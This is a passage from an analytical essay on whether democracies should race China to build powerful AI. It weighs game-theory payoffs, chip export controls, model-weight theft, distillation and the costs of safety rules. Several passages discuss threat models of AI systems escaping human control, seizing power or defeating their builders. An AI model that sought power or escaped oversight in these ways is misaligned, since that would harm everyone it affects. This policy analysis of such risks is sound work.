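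In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei spends more time on the dangers. He asks what would happen if 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appeared somewhere in the world around 2027. If one country's military controlled them all, he thinks other countries could resist about as well as mice could resist humans. He shares Drexler's fear that an autocracy with such machines would no longer depend on people who might refuse its orders.

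He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party and second most about democracies with advanced AI, ahead of other undemocratic countries and AI companies. He would arm democracies with AI but forbid them to use it for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home.

Amodei has a commercial stake in this question. Anthropic sells the technology that he wants democracies to scale up, it supplies American intelligence and defence agencies, and limits on chip sales hold back its Chinese competitors. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that Sam Altman of OpenAI has made a similar case for democracies, and that OpenAI has cited the race with China in arguing against rules on copyrighted material. Amodei is open about his position and calls for close scrutiny of AI companies, but his business depends on the judgement that democracies can scale quickly without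 losing control.

### Could the leader dominate?

Some country or company is always ahead in any technology. With AI, this matters only if powerful systems are coming soon whatever governments decide, and if being ahead brings real power over others.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out two conditions for the first superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage. Its abilities would have to arrive in a sudden jump, because gradual progress would give rivals time to build their own systems or interfere. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because the owner would not have a decisive advantage over a country that could still destroy a few of the owner's cities.

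Amodei thinks AI might meet both conditions. As in the dominance doctrine, a leader that used AI to improve AI might pull steadily further ahead. Besides finding submarines, AI might manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. It might also let a country take over others through surveillance and propaganda, with no clear moment when a nuclear threat would make sense. He thinks the stakes are too high to rely on deterrence, though he does not claim that any of this would work.

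Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more sceptical. They suggest that a country's ability to dominate a rival may depend on how far ahead its AI is, whereas they think supporters of racing imagine that a country whose AI reaches a certain level can dominate everyone below it. A country with AI at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Large gaps may be hard to open because catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, and rivals can train their systems on the leader's outputs or steal its model. Most estimates put AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five would keep out the best-resourced state attackers. Rapid self-improvement by AI could still open a large gap, but it would also make it more likely that no human controlled the result.

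If these doubts are right, coming second is bad but survivable, and getting there first is much less urgent. Amodei has a further argument that does not depend on world domination. Even if several powers had equally good AI, each autocracy could use its own to repress its population permanently, as the three blocs do in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. This is a good reason to keep powerful AI away from dictators, but to do that a democracy would have to both come first and stop autocracies from building the same systems a year or two later.

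### Do democracies behave better?

The most relevant research concerns the "democratic peace", the finding that democracies rarely if ever go to war with each other. In 1988 the political scientist Jack Levy wrote that this came as close as anything to an empirical law in international relations.

The number of wars between democracies depends on the definitions of war and democracy. The standard data set, the Correlates of War, counts a conflict between states as a war only if it causes at least 1,000 battle deaths. Researchers often measure democracy with the Polity project's scores, which run from −10 to +10, and treat 6 or 7 as the minimum for a democracy. They then check which pairs of countries fought each year.

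Some possible wars between democracies are borderline cases. India and Pakistan both had elected governments when they fought over Kargil, in Kashmir, in 1999, and the death toll was near the threshold for counting as a war. Britain declared war on democratic Finland in 1941, but the two hardly fought. Stricter definitions remove most of these exceptions but also leave fewer democracies to study.

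Chance might explain part of the early record of peace between democracies, because wars are rare and, before 1945, democracies were too. After 1945, the peace might have held because most democracies were on the same side against the Soviet Union. But Kosuke Imai and James Lo calculated in 2021 that a hidden cause would have to be 47 times more common among pairs of democracies than among other pairs to fully account for the peace between democracies.

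Critics have had more success challenging the explanations for peace between democracies. Sebastian Rosato argued in 2003 that democracies do not reliably treat each other with trust and respect. During the Cold War, for example, the United States helped overthrow elected governments in Iran and Guatemala. He also doubted that elections make leaders more careful about war, since a dictator who loses a war may face prison or death. He suggested that American power had kept the peace among America's allies. Erik Gartzke argued in 2007 that economic development, open capital markets and shared interests account for the peace, and that democracy has no clear effect once a statistical model includes them. Allan Dafoe replied in 2011 that the effect of democracy returns after some corrections to Gartzke's analysis.

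This dispute matters because, if trade and American protection kept the peace between democracies, that peace might not survive a technology that weakened both. Gubrud expected molecular manufacturing to shrink trade.

Even if democracy is the true cause, the finding is about how democracies treat each other. It gives some reason to think an entente would hold together, but it offers China and Russia no reassurance, because democracies often fight countries that are not democracies. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003, and Britain and France ruled large empires while voters at home elected their governments. One common explanation for the democratic peace is that voters dislike losing lives and money in wars. If a country could win with machines, losing few of its own people and spending little, much of that restraint would disappear.

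The United States, a democracy, is the only country that has used nuclear weapons in war. In August 1945 it destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with bombs that American voters had not known existed, killing well over 100,000 people. But it then held a nuclear monopoly for four years and did not attack the Soviet Union. The case for a democracy getting there first assumes only that a democracy is less likely than an autocracy to abuse its power, and few people would have preferred Hitler or Stalin to have had that monopoly.

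The comparison also depends on which democracy leads and who governs it. A writer in the American magazine Current Affairs accuses Amodei of dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while helping to arm a president who has invaded one country and is trying to starve another.

The V-Dem Institute, a research group at the University of Gothenburg, sorts governments into four classes, from most to least democratic: liberal democracy, electoral democracy, electoral autocracy and closed autocracy. Electoral democracies hold free and fair elections, and liberal democracies also have courts and legislatures that effectively limit the executive. In its March 2026 report, V-Dem moved the United States from liberal democracy to electoral democracy. V-Dem relies heavily on experts' judgements, which some political scientists think have become too gloomy.

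V-Dem still rates the United States well above China, which it counts as a closed autocracy, so the new classification does not reverse the premise. But it does weaken the premise, which relies mainly on strong limits on the executive to stop a leader from abusing a decisive advantage. Amodei himself writes that such safeguards are eroding in some democracies.

### What if nobody controls the winner?

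The physicist Max Tegmark, who leads an AI safety group at MIT, replied to Amodei's first essay that the entente would start a "suicide race". The winner of an ordinary arms race at least ends up stronger than its rival, he argued, but in this one disaster would strike both countries as soon as either succeeded. Tegmark believes researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. A democratic government could not direct an AI system that had escaped human control, even if its own country had built it.

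He notes that supporters of the entente accept that AI smarter than humans could take over, but they expect to stay in control of theirs. The winner's politics matter only if the winner keeps control. They will probably matter if the chance of that is 90%, but if it is 10%, they probably won't, and racing mainly makes a takeover happen sooner. Two people who fear a Chinese superintelligence equally can therefore disagree about whether to race because they estimate the chance of keeping control differently.

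Tegmark instead proposes moving at full speed on "tool AI", meaning controllable systems that meet national safety standards. Developers would have to quantify the risk of AGI before building it, as makers of jet engines and nuclear reactors do for their products. He thinks the United States and China would each adopt such rules out of self-interest and then press other countries to do the same. But people could use powerful tools to build the systems he wants to prevent, and American restraint would not guarantee Chinese restraint.

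Amodei replied to this kind of pessimism in 2026. He thinks people who make the usual argument that AI will seek power mistake a vague story about incentives for a proof, and assume that an AI model pursues only one narrow goal. In his company's research, models seem to pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the human writing they train on. He still considers loss of control a real risk, because AI systems are unpredictable and some of their strange behaviour could be destructive.

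Nobody has a reliable figure for this risk. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, though such an AI would not necessarily gain power.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept the two assumptions behind the case for racing, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. They ask what else would happen if both were true. They take no position on how likely loss of control is.

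One result could be a preventive attack. China might bet that a cyber or conventional strike on American data centres would not escalate into nuclear war. In one war game about such a race, the players who fell behind regularly turned to military force.

Katzke and Futerman see three ways in which the United States could avoid this danger, and each undermines the case for racing:

- China might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then China would not be racing either, and the United States would have no need to hurry.
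- The United States might hide its project. But so large a project would be hard to conceal, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.
- China might hold back from attacking because it expected to win. But then the race would be very close, and the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

The same assumptions make losing control more dangerous. A system that could defeat any army could defeat the army of the country that built it. It would probably have to improve very fast to give a decisive advantage, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. If people did control it, the few who did would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens, and could use it to end the American democracy that the race was meant to save.

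These objections apply to people who expect a sudden and decisive breakthrough. Someone who expects gradual progress and a modest lead can avoid the trap, but has less reason to race. Governments may also believe in superintelligence enough to fund a race but not enough to start a war over it. The risk of war would then be lower than Katzke and Futerman fear, but the risk of losing control would remain.

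They admit that a rational government might race anyway, and give an example. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling it. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control. Building therefore carries a 10% chance of the worst outcome, compared with 20% for waiting, so it builds.

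Small changes to this example reverse the decision. Waiting would be safer if the chance of losing control were 25%, or if an agreement with inspections cut the chance of a Chinese project from 20% to 5%.

The answer also changes if human extinction is worse than Chinese domination. Suppose the harm from domination is 1 and the harm from extinction is 10, and that China would have the same 10% chance of losing control. The expected harm is then 0.1 × 10 = 1 from building and 0.2 × (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.38 from waiting. The physicist Arthur Compton held an extreme version of this view. Discussing the fear that the first atomic test would burn up the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind.

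### Should a country race if its rival might?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a table of payoffs to model two countries that each decide whether to race or hold back, and they change the numbers as their argument proceeds. Here are the payoffs for one country; the other's are the mirror image.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
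| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that the winner can dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival holds back, a country gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the country gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Each country therefore races whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 3.

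In the next row, the risks of a mutual race lower its value to 1. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. An AI system could seize power, or people could misuse one that obeys them. A country could start a preventive war. Rapid changes could accumulate until society broke down, or people could gradually hand over power to machines. Making AI do what its designers intend would remove only the danger of an AI seizing power.

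They also think a race makes safety research less useful. A test showing that a system is dangerous helps only if the developer is willing to stop. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before a stronger one replaces it. But this change to the numbers does not alter the decision, because 4 is still more than 3 and 1 is more than 0.

In the third row, racing alone is worth only 3, since the winner may be unable to dominate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but a country with these payoffs still has no reason to hold back, because racing is just as good as holding back if the rival holds back and better if the rival races.

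The decision changes only in the last row, where both countries gain from joint safety research, common standards and a lower risk of war. Each country then does best by copying the other. Holding back scores 5 against 3 for racing if the rival holds back, but racing scores 1 against 0 for holding back if the rival races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or a trust dilemma, and Katzke and Futerman also think it is the right model. Either both countries hold back or both race, depending on what each expects the other to do.

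The table can also show how much trust a country would need. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 5*p*, and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Holding back is better when

5*p* > 1 + 2*p*, which simplifies to *p* > 1/3.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the payoffs means much, and the threshold does change a lot with their exact values. If racing alone were worth 4.5, a country would need to be more than two-thirds sure that its rival would hold back. The case for restraint also depends heavily on the step from 3 to 5, which assumes that cooperation works. They leave open how likely governments are to cooperate to that extent.

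Their numbers may also overstate the value of racing, because they leave out the possibility that a mutual race could end in something worse than a rival's victory, such as human extinction. If a mutual race were worth −1, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival was certain to race, which is Tegmark's position.

### What if rivals refuse to cooperate?

A supporter of the entente can answer that a country should not rely on a rival's restraint for its survival. Given the payoffs in the table, a country that is sure its rival will race should race too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case because they think it is unrealistic. No country is certain to race, and each is less likely to race if the other holds back.

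Democracies can begin the entente strategy without a rival's cooperation. If China refuses, the coalition takes the lead anyway, denies China the best chips, and keeps offering to share the benefits until China would lose too much by refusing. Amodei argues that, at some level, democracies can answer autocratic threats only by matching and outclassing autocracies militarily. A coalition with the best AI could contain autocracies and limit how they use the technology. He also wants an international taboo on the worst uses of AI, some of which he thinks should count as crimes against humanity. He wants democracies to set the terms of cooperation from a position of strength.

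Deterrence is another option. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that each great power should threaten to sabotage any rival project that came close to superintelligence, with cyberattacks first and missiles as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not decide whether the plan is worth the risk. They think it could buy time, but probably not for long, because better algorithms and chips will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary. If the projects became hard to hack, only the threat of missiles would be left.

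The entente's offer looks much less generous to China's leaders. They would have to accept permanent military inferiority, and to them 1991 is the year a communist superpower fell apart. Katzke and Futerman cite Amodei's talk of military superiority and an eternal 1991 as the kind of language that gives China and Russia clear reason to fear for their security.

The plan also breaks Drexler's 1986 condition that democracies must not threaten any government's control of its own territory. Amodei wants democratic intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". In 2024 he also hoped that AI that dictators could not block would help dissidents undermine repressive governments. Many people would welcome that result, but rulers who expect to lose power whether or not they accept the offer have little reason to accept it, and their enmity in the racing model would be close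 to 1.

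## How can democracies gain and keep an early lead, and what is the lead for?

Democracies must be ahead to set terms for others, as Amodei proposes, and well ahead to be as cautious as Drexler wanted. In *2028* (2026), Anthropic estimates that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over Chinese developers if they tighten controls on chips and stop Chinese companies from copying American models. Recent estimates mostly put the present lead at three to nine months. Anthropic has a commercial stake in the competition, so its figures need checking against other people's.

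### Money and people

Paying for more research is the obvious way to get ahead, and Americans have done far more of it than the Chinese. According to the law professor Gilad Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), private investors put $109 billion into American AI in 2024 and $9.3 billion into Chinese AI. That money pays for experiments, salaries and data centres.

A democracy that gains a lead cannot keep the results of its research at home. Abiri cites a finding that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had taken their first degree in China. A country that recruits such researchers can also lose them. When they change jobs, they take with them a sense of which methods work, and confidentiality agreements cannot fully cover that knowledge. Developers also released about two-thirds of new foundation models (large general-purpose models) openly in 2023.

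A lead in funding tends to move rivals forward too. The lead lasts longer if the money buys things that rivals cannot copy or hire, which in AI mostly means chips.

### The chip supply chain

The most advanced AI chips depend on a few companies, nearly all of them in democracies. Nvidia and AMD design chips in the United States, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Governments that control these companies' exports can limit the AI a rival trains this year by refusing to sell it finished chips. Blocking sales of the machines also limits the chips it can make for years afterwards.

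Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei, a leading Chinese chipmaker, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, putting Nvidia ahead by 25 to 1 and then 50 to 1. The analysis measures computing power in total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's peak speed with the length of the numbers it works on. But Chinese developers also use American chips that they have stockpiled, bought, rented or smuggled. Anthropic cites an estimate that America would lead by about 11 to 1 in the compute each country can use, assuming Washington tightens its rules.

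Other estimates are in the same range. Abiri cites a RAND commentary from 2025 that gave the United States about ten times China's AI computing capacity. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander reports projections by the Institute for Progress of how much compute each country would add in 2026. The United States would add:

- 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips;
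- 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate;
- about twice as much if Washington allowed large direct sales of advanced chips.

The 4% figure is therefore plausible for domestic production, but it is little guide to the size of the American advantage. That advantage is about 15 times smaller in the last projection than in the first, depending on what Washington permits and what it manages to stop.

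### Export controls and rented chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In December 2025 Trump relaxed the policy, saying that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip though not its best, to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that followed in January, including independent testing in the United States, a 25% tariff, and a cap on shipments to China at half the quantity sold to American customers.

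By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Many of those sales may never happen. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping, and around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter mainland China, where the government wants companies to buy Chinese chips.

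Export controls can also fail because the officials in charge do not want to apply them strictly. The Information reported in *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* that, according to three people, the head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals.

Renting computing capacity was a larger gap. The bureau had long advised that this was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. Anthropic points to a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models in Southeast Asian data centres, on chips that nobody could legally send to China.

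On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to close this gap, effective three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies based in China or other listed countries, or to their foreign subsidiaries. That is the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

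*Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains two provisions against evasion. The limit applies across linked data centres, so a provider cannot avoid it by spreading a customer over several sites. And if a data centre will not give enough information about its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knew who they were. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule also covers chips already installed abroad. Operators who already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence.

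Most shipments of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, regardless of who will use them. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes an exemption for recipients with American headquarters, who must report monthly.

Officials will consider data-centre applications case by case rather than refuse them all, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so the rule's effect depends on how many they approve. The rule may also be open to challenge in court. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had backed a bill to extend its authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority, but Congress has not passed the bill. A Chinese company might still rent a few hundred chips from each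 of several unconnected operators, although scattered chips are much less useful for training one large model.

Smuggling also continues. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alexander puts the bureau's budget for this work at about $50 million a year.

Early signs suggest the tighter rules are having an effect. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu has postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, while data centres in the region have spare capacity.

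### Theft of the model itself

Training produces a set of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model without training it. A rival that stole the weights of the best American model could erase the lead in a day, at least until the next model came out. The rival would still need chips to run many copies, so an advantage in compute limits the damage.

Developers protect weights by restricting who can access them and watching for unusual copying. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on AI safety, requires large developers to report how they secure unreleased weights. Alexander calls it the strictest existing AI cybersecurity regulation, but the passage he quotes only requires developers to disclose their security practices, not to reach a given level of security. The November chip rule, by contrast, dropped an export control on model weights that the Biden administration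 had introduced and nobody had enforced.

Employees are a risk as well as outsiders, because they need access to do their jobs. Ding Linwei, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of the company's AI trade secrets to a personal account while secretly working with two Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026, and he received a one-year sentence in September, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026). An insider with the right access could steal a model's weights instead of documents. The weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, and other developers soon built a family of models on them.

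### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains another model to produce similar answers. Companies routinely do this to make cheaper versions of their own models, but it also works on a competitor's model.

Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this on a large scale. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made a similar accusation on 8 September. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on the practice.

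American companies can close suspicious accounts, share information about attackers, and hide the reasoning their models produce before answering, so copiers have less to learn from. Anthropic also wants Congress to make clear that distillation attacks are illegal. These measures make copying slower and more expensive, but they cannot stop it completely, because a company that sells access to a model has to show customers its answers, and a copier can pose as a customer.

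Distillation is only one way to benefit from coming second. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. A Chinese laboratory that trails by a few months knows which expensive methods worked. It can also buy the same specialised training data for less and read what American researchers publish.

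### Do controls backfire?

Critics of export controls say they push China to build its own chips. While lobbying to sell the H200, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that keeping American chipmakers out of China could benefit their Chinese competitors. DeepSeek is now moving from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's and rewriting its software to suit them. Abiri adds that scarcity has forced Chinese developers to find methods that need less computing power.

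Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its main chip programmes years before the controls. Alexander doubts that selling chips to China would make it stop these programmes, since the state can keep funding its own industry even when better foreign chips are on sale. He expects China's chip shortage to last into the 2030s. Anthropic also points out that researchers need compute to discover efficient methods.

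These replies are fairly convincing about China's aims but less so about its speed. Huawei gains customers when Chinese companies cannot rely on Nvidia, and those customers give it more money and experience to improve its chips. Controls probably give democracies a larger lead now but bring Chinese self-sufficiency forward somewhat. That trade-off is worthwhile if the next few years are decisive, but not if powerful AI takes until 2040.

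The other objection is that controls make China more hostile. The administration issued the November rule on the day Trump set off to meet Xi in Shenzhen, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The next day China's commerce ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls and threatened countermeasures, as reported in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). By 1 December Beijing had restricted exports of some advanced robots, Washington had announced plans for 20% tariffs on Chinese goods, and a trade truce was due to expire in January, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* (2026).

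The two countries had many other disputes, so the chip rule cannot explain all of this. Still, in the racing model a longer lead reduces the danger only if it does not increase the rival's enmity by a larger proportion. Anthropic answers that the United States has the best chance of productive talks on AI safety when it is far ahead. That could be true if the rival has given up hope of catching up, but a rival that still has hope may just try harder.

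### How long is the lead?

Most estimates of the lead start from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. One way to convert scores into a lead in months is to find when an American model first reached the best Chinese model's score.

Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were three to six months behind the frontier. Many of the best are Chinese. Epoch AI, a research group, compared Zhipu's GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and found a gap of six to seven months. ChinaTalk also puts the gap at about six or seven months. Tom's Hardware, which reports the Mozilla and Epoch AI figures, suggests the gap could reach nine months if the measures against distillation work.

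Scores without dates can give a very different impression of the lead. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis based on the LiveBench test, on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4. The gap had been 15% earlier in the year. Yet on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines a wide range of tests, Tom's Hardware reports 47 points for the leading Chinese model and 65 for the leading American one, a gap of 28%. These comparisons used different models and tests. A small gap in scores can also correspond to a long gap in time if a test is too easy to separate the best models.

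Rankings also change quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on Artificial Analysis's ranking in July to ninth by mid-September, after American companies released newer models. All these estimates compare released models, and companies on either side may have better ones they have not released.

A government thinking of slowing down may need to estimate what the gap between American and Chinese models would become if American companies slowed down, rather than measure today's gap. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask this question and separate what Chinese developers can do with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States by smuggling, distillation and other means.

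ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind, about twice the present gap, if it could not follow American work so closely. The estimate is less certain than a comparison of existing models, since nobody can observe a Chinese AI industry cut off from American work. But it fits Alexander's rule of thumb that ten times the compute gives a lead of one to two years. If both are about right, following American work has shortened China's lag by roughly seven months.

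### Spending a lead

Besides time for the caution Drexler wanted, Anthropic expects a lead to bring influence over international rules and bargaining power with Beijing.

A lead can also give defenders time. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software flaws. Using the model, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a hostile government had developed a model this capable first, it could have exploited those flaws while defenders were still looking for them.

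Using a lead for caution shortens it. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead, and its companies stop developing more capable models for four months to test and secure the ones they have. If Chinese companies continue at full speed, the American lead falls to three months. A second four-month pause would put the United States a month behind.

More generally, let *L* be the lead and *T* the length of the programme, both in months. Let *a* be the leader's speed during the programme and *r* the rival's, each as a fraction of a normal pace that is the same for both. The lead that remains is

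*L* − *T*(*r* − *a*).

If the leader stops completely, *a* is 0. This table shows the remaining lead for two starting leads: today's seven months, and 18 months, the middle of Anthropic's target range. A minus sign means the rival has moved ahead.

| Length of programme | 7-month lead, rival at full speed | 7-month lead, rival at half speed | 18-month lead, rival at full speed | 18-month lead, rival at half speed |
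|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 | 5 | 14 | 16 |
| 8 months | −1 | 3 | 10 | 14 |
| 12 months | −5 | 1 | 6 | 12 |

A rival that depends on following the leader would probably slow down when the leader stopped producing anything new to follow, though half speed is only an assumption. At half speed, even today's lead would be just enough for a year's pause. If the rival kept going at full speed, the same pause would need a lead of more than 12 months.

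A country can also shrink its lead by going faster. Suppose that at the normal pace American companies would build a dangerous kind of AI in 12 months and Chinese companies in 19. If the Americans speed up by half, they get there in 8 months. If the Chinese speed up equally by copying them, they get there in about 12.7 months. The lead has fallen from 7 months to less than 5, and safety researchers have 4 fewer months to prepare.

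ChinaTalk also considers a milder course, in which companies keep developing models but test each one for longer before releasing it. Suppose learning from American models puts Chinese developers six months ahead of where they would otherwise be. If American companies delay releases by six months, Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the real gap might hardly change and could even grow. But a release delay does not slow the development of capabilities inside the companies, so it does little to reduce the risk of losing control of a model before its release.

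### What do safety rules cost?

Alexander estimated the cost of the safety laws that American politicians have seriously considered, such as SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These laws mainly require the largest developers to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic risks and protect whistleblowers. He estimated that the testing would cost about $25 million a year, roughly a thousandth of the $25 billion or more needed to train a model like GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would raise the total to about 1% of training costs. He added another 1% for possible future rules on outside audits and chip tracking.

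A country that could have trained a model ten times as large as its rival's could train one about 9.8 times as large if the rules added 2% to its costs. If a tenfold advantage gives a lead of one to two years, and equal multiples of compute add equal amounts of time, the rules would shorten that lead by three to six days. If they added 10% to costs, they would shorten it by two to four weeks.

Alexander accepts that many such burdens together could decide a close race. On the same assumptions, ten rules that each added 10% would cause a delay of five to ten months, as long as the whole present lead. His estimate covers only rules of this kind, and making companies stop development for four months would be a far larger burden than 2%.

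Some rules could lengthen the lead. A company that secures its model weights so that an AI can't escape also protects them from spies, and chips that report their location are harder to smuggle.

Abiri asks whether dropping safety rules would produce a useful lead. Dropping them would make sense, Abiri argues, only if the extra speed produced a lasting advantage, the rules really slowed developers down, and being first added more to national security than hasty deployment took away. Abiri rejects all three claims.

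Abiri cites the Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from anonymous models, as evidence against a lasting advantage. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Abiri also disputes the claim that rules slow developers down, noting that China has binding rules too. Baidu had to hold back its ERNIE Bot for about six months while regulators assessed it. Abiri also cites a British scheme that let financial companies test new products under supervision, which cut the average time to approval by 40%.

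The evidence on speed is weaker than the evidence on copying. The British regulator chose which companies to admit, and selling a financial product is not much like training a frontier model. The ERNIE Bot case shows that China regulates too, but also that regulation can delay a product by half a year. Abiri's point about short leads is stronger, and the estimates of six or seven months broadly support it. If rivals catch up within months, deregulation gains a country little time, while the dangers of a badly tested system may last. But a short lead also leaves little time for caution, so anyone who accepts Abiri's argument has a reason to protect both the lead and the rules.

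### When is a lead large enough?

Amodei accepted this in September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, so they should make the lead as large as possible.

Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that the United States would ever use a lead to slow down. People in Washington told Qian that stricter controls would make the country more comfortable with slowing down, but none could say how large a lead would be enough. Chinese models have trailed on benchmarks for the past year, yet Americans still describe China as catching up or even winning. Some suspect that China has an advantage the benchmarks miss, and others point to its strength in other areas. If fear determines how large a lead Americans think they need, that requirement can grow as fast as their actual lead. Anthropic's paper sets a target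 lead of 12 to 24 months but does not specify how much of it should be used to slow down.

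## Can a programme be secret enough to keep its lead and open enough to be held to account?

A programme keeps its lead only while rivals cannot copy its technology, so it has to keep secrets. But voters, courts and journalists cannot restrain a programme they know nothing about. Drexler's strategy relies on both the lead and this restraint.

His call for open institutions left room for some secrecy. He suggested that once developers had used the first molecular assemblers to make safer, limited ones, they could destroy the records of how they had made the originals. This would prevent anyone from stealing the records later. But laboratory records also show who ordered the work, what the developers tested and what went wrong, and an investigator might need that evidence years later.

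Rivals and citizens mostly want different facts, which reduces the conflict between secrecy and accountability. A rival wants to know how to build the technology. Citizens can judge a programme fairly well if they know that it exists, what it is for, who can order its use and under what rules. Even those facts can help a rival, though. In the 1991 scenario of an arms race among allies, learning that a Japanese device worked was enough to make other countries fund their own.

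### How a free press checks power

Officials can lose an election, a budget or their freedom when a newspaper publishes what a reporter has found out about them. Those who expect this may behave well without any story appearing, so much of the press's influence is invisible.

*The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, a 2002 article by the economists Besley and Burgess, uses a model of elections to show how news coverage can make politicians more responsive. In the model, some politicians always help people in need, some never do, and opportunists help only if it wins them votes. Voters cannot see a politician's effort directly, but some of them learn about it from the news. An opportunist gains more from effort when more voters learn about it. Newspapers change only the opportunists' behaviour, and only when the election is in doubt, because a politician who is certain to win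 or lose gains nothing from effort.

Besley and Burgess tested the idea by looking at how much food the governments of 16 Indian states distributed when harvests fell between 1958 and 1992. In a state with median newspaper circulation, a 10% fall in food production was associated with a 1% rise in food distribution. In a state with higher circulation than three-quarters of the others, the rise was 2.28%. Governments also spent more on flood relief in states where people bought more newspapers.

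The effect came from newspapers in regional languages, which carry local news. Circulation in English and Hindi made no clear difference. This makes it less likely that states with more newspapers were simply better run, because general social progress would probably have raised English and Hindi circulation too.

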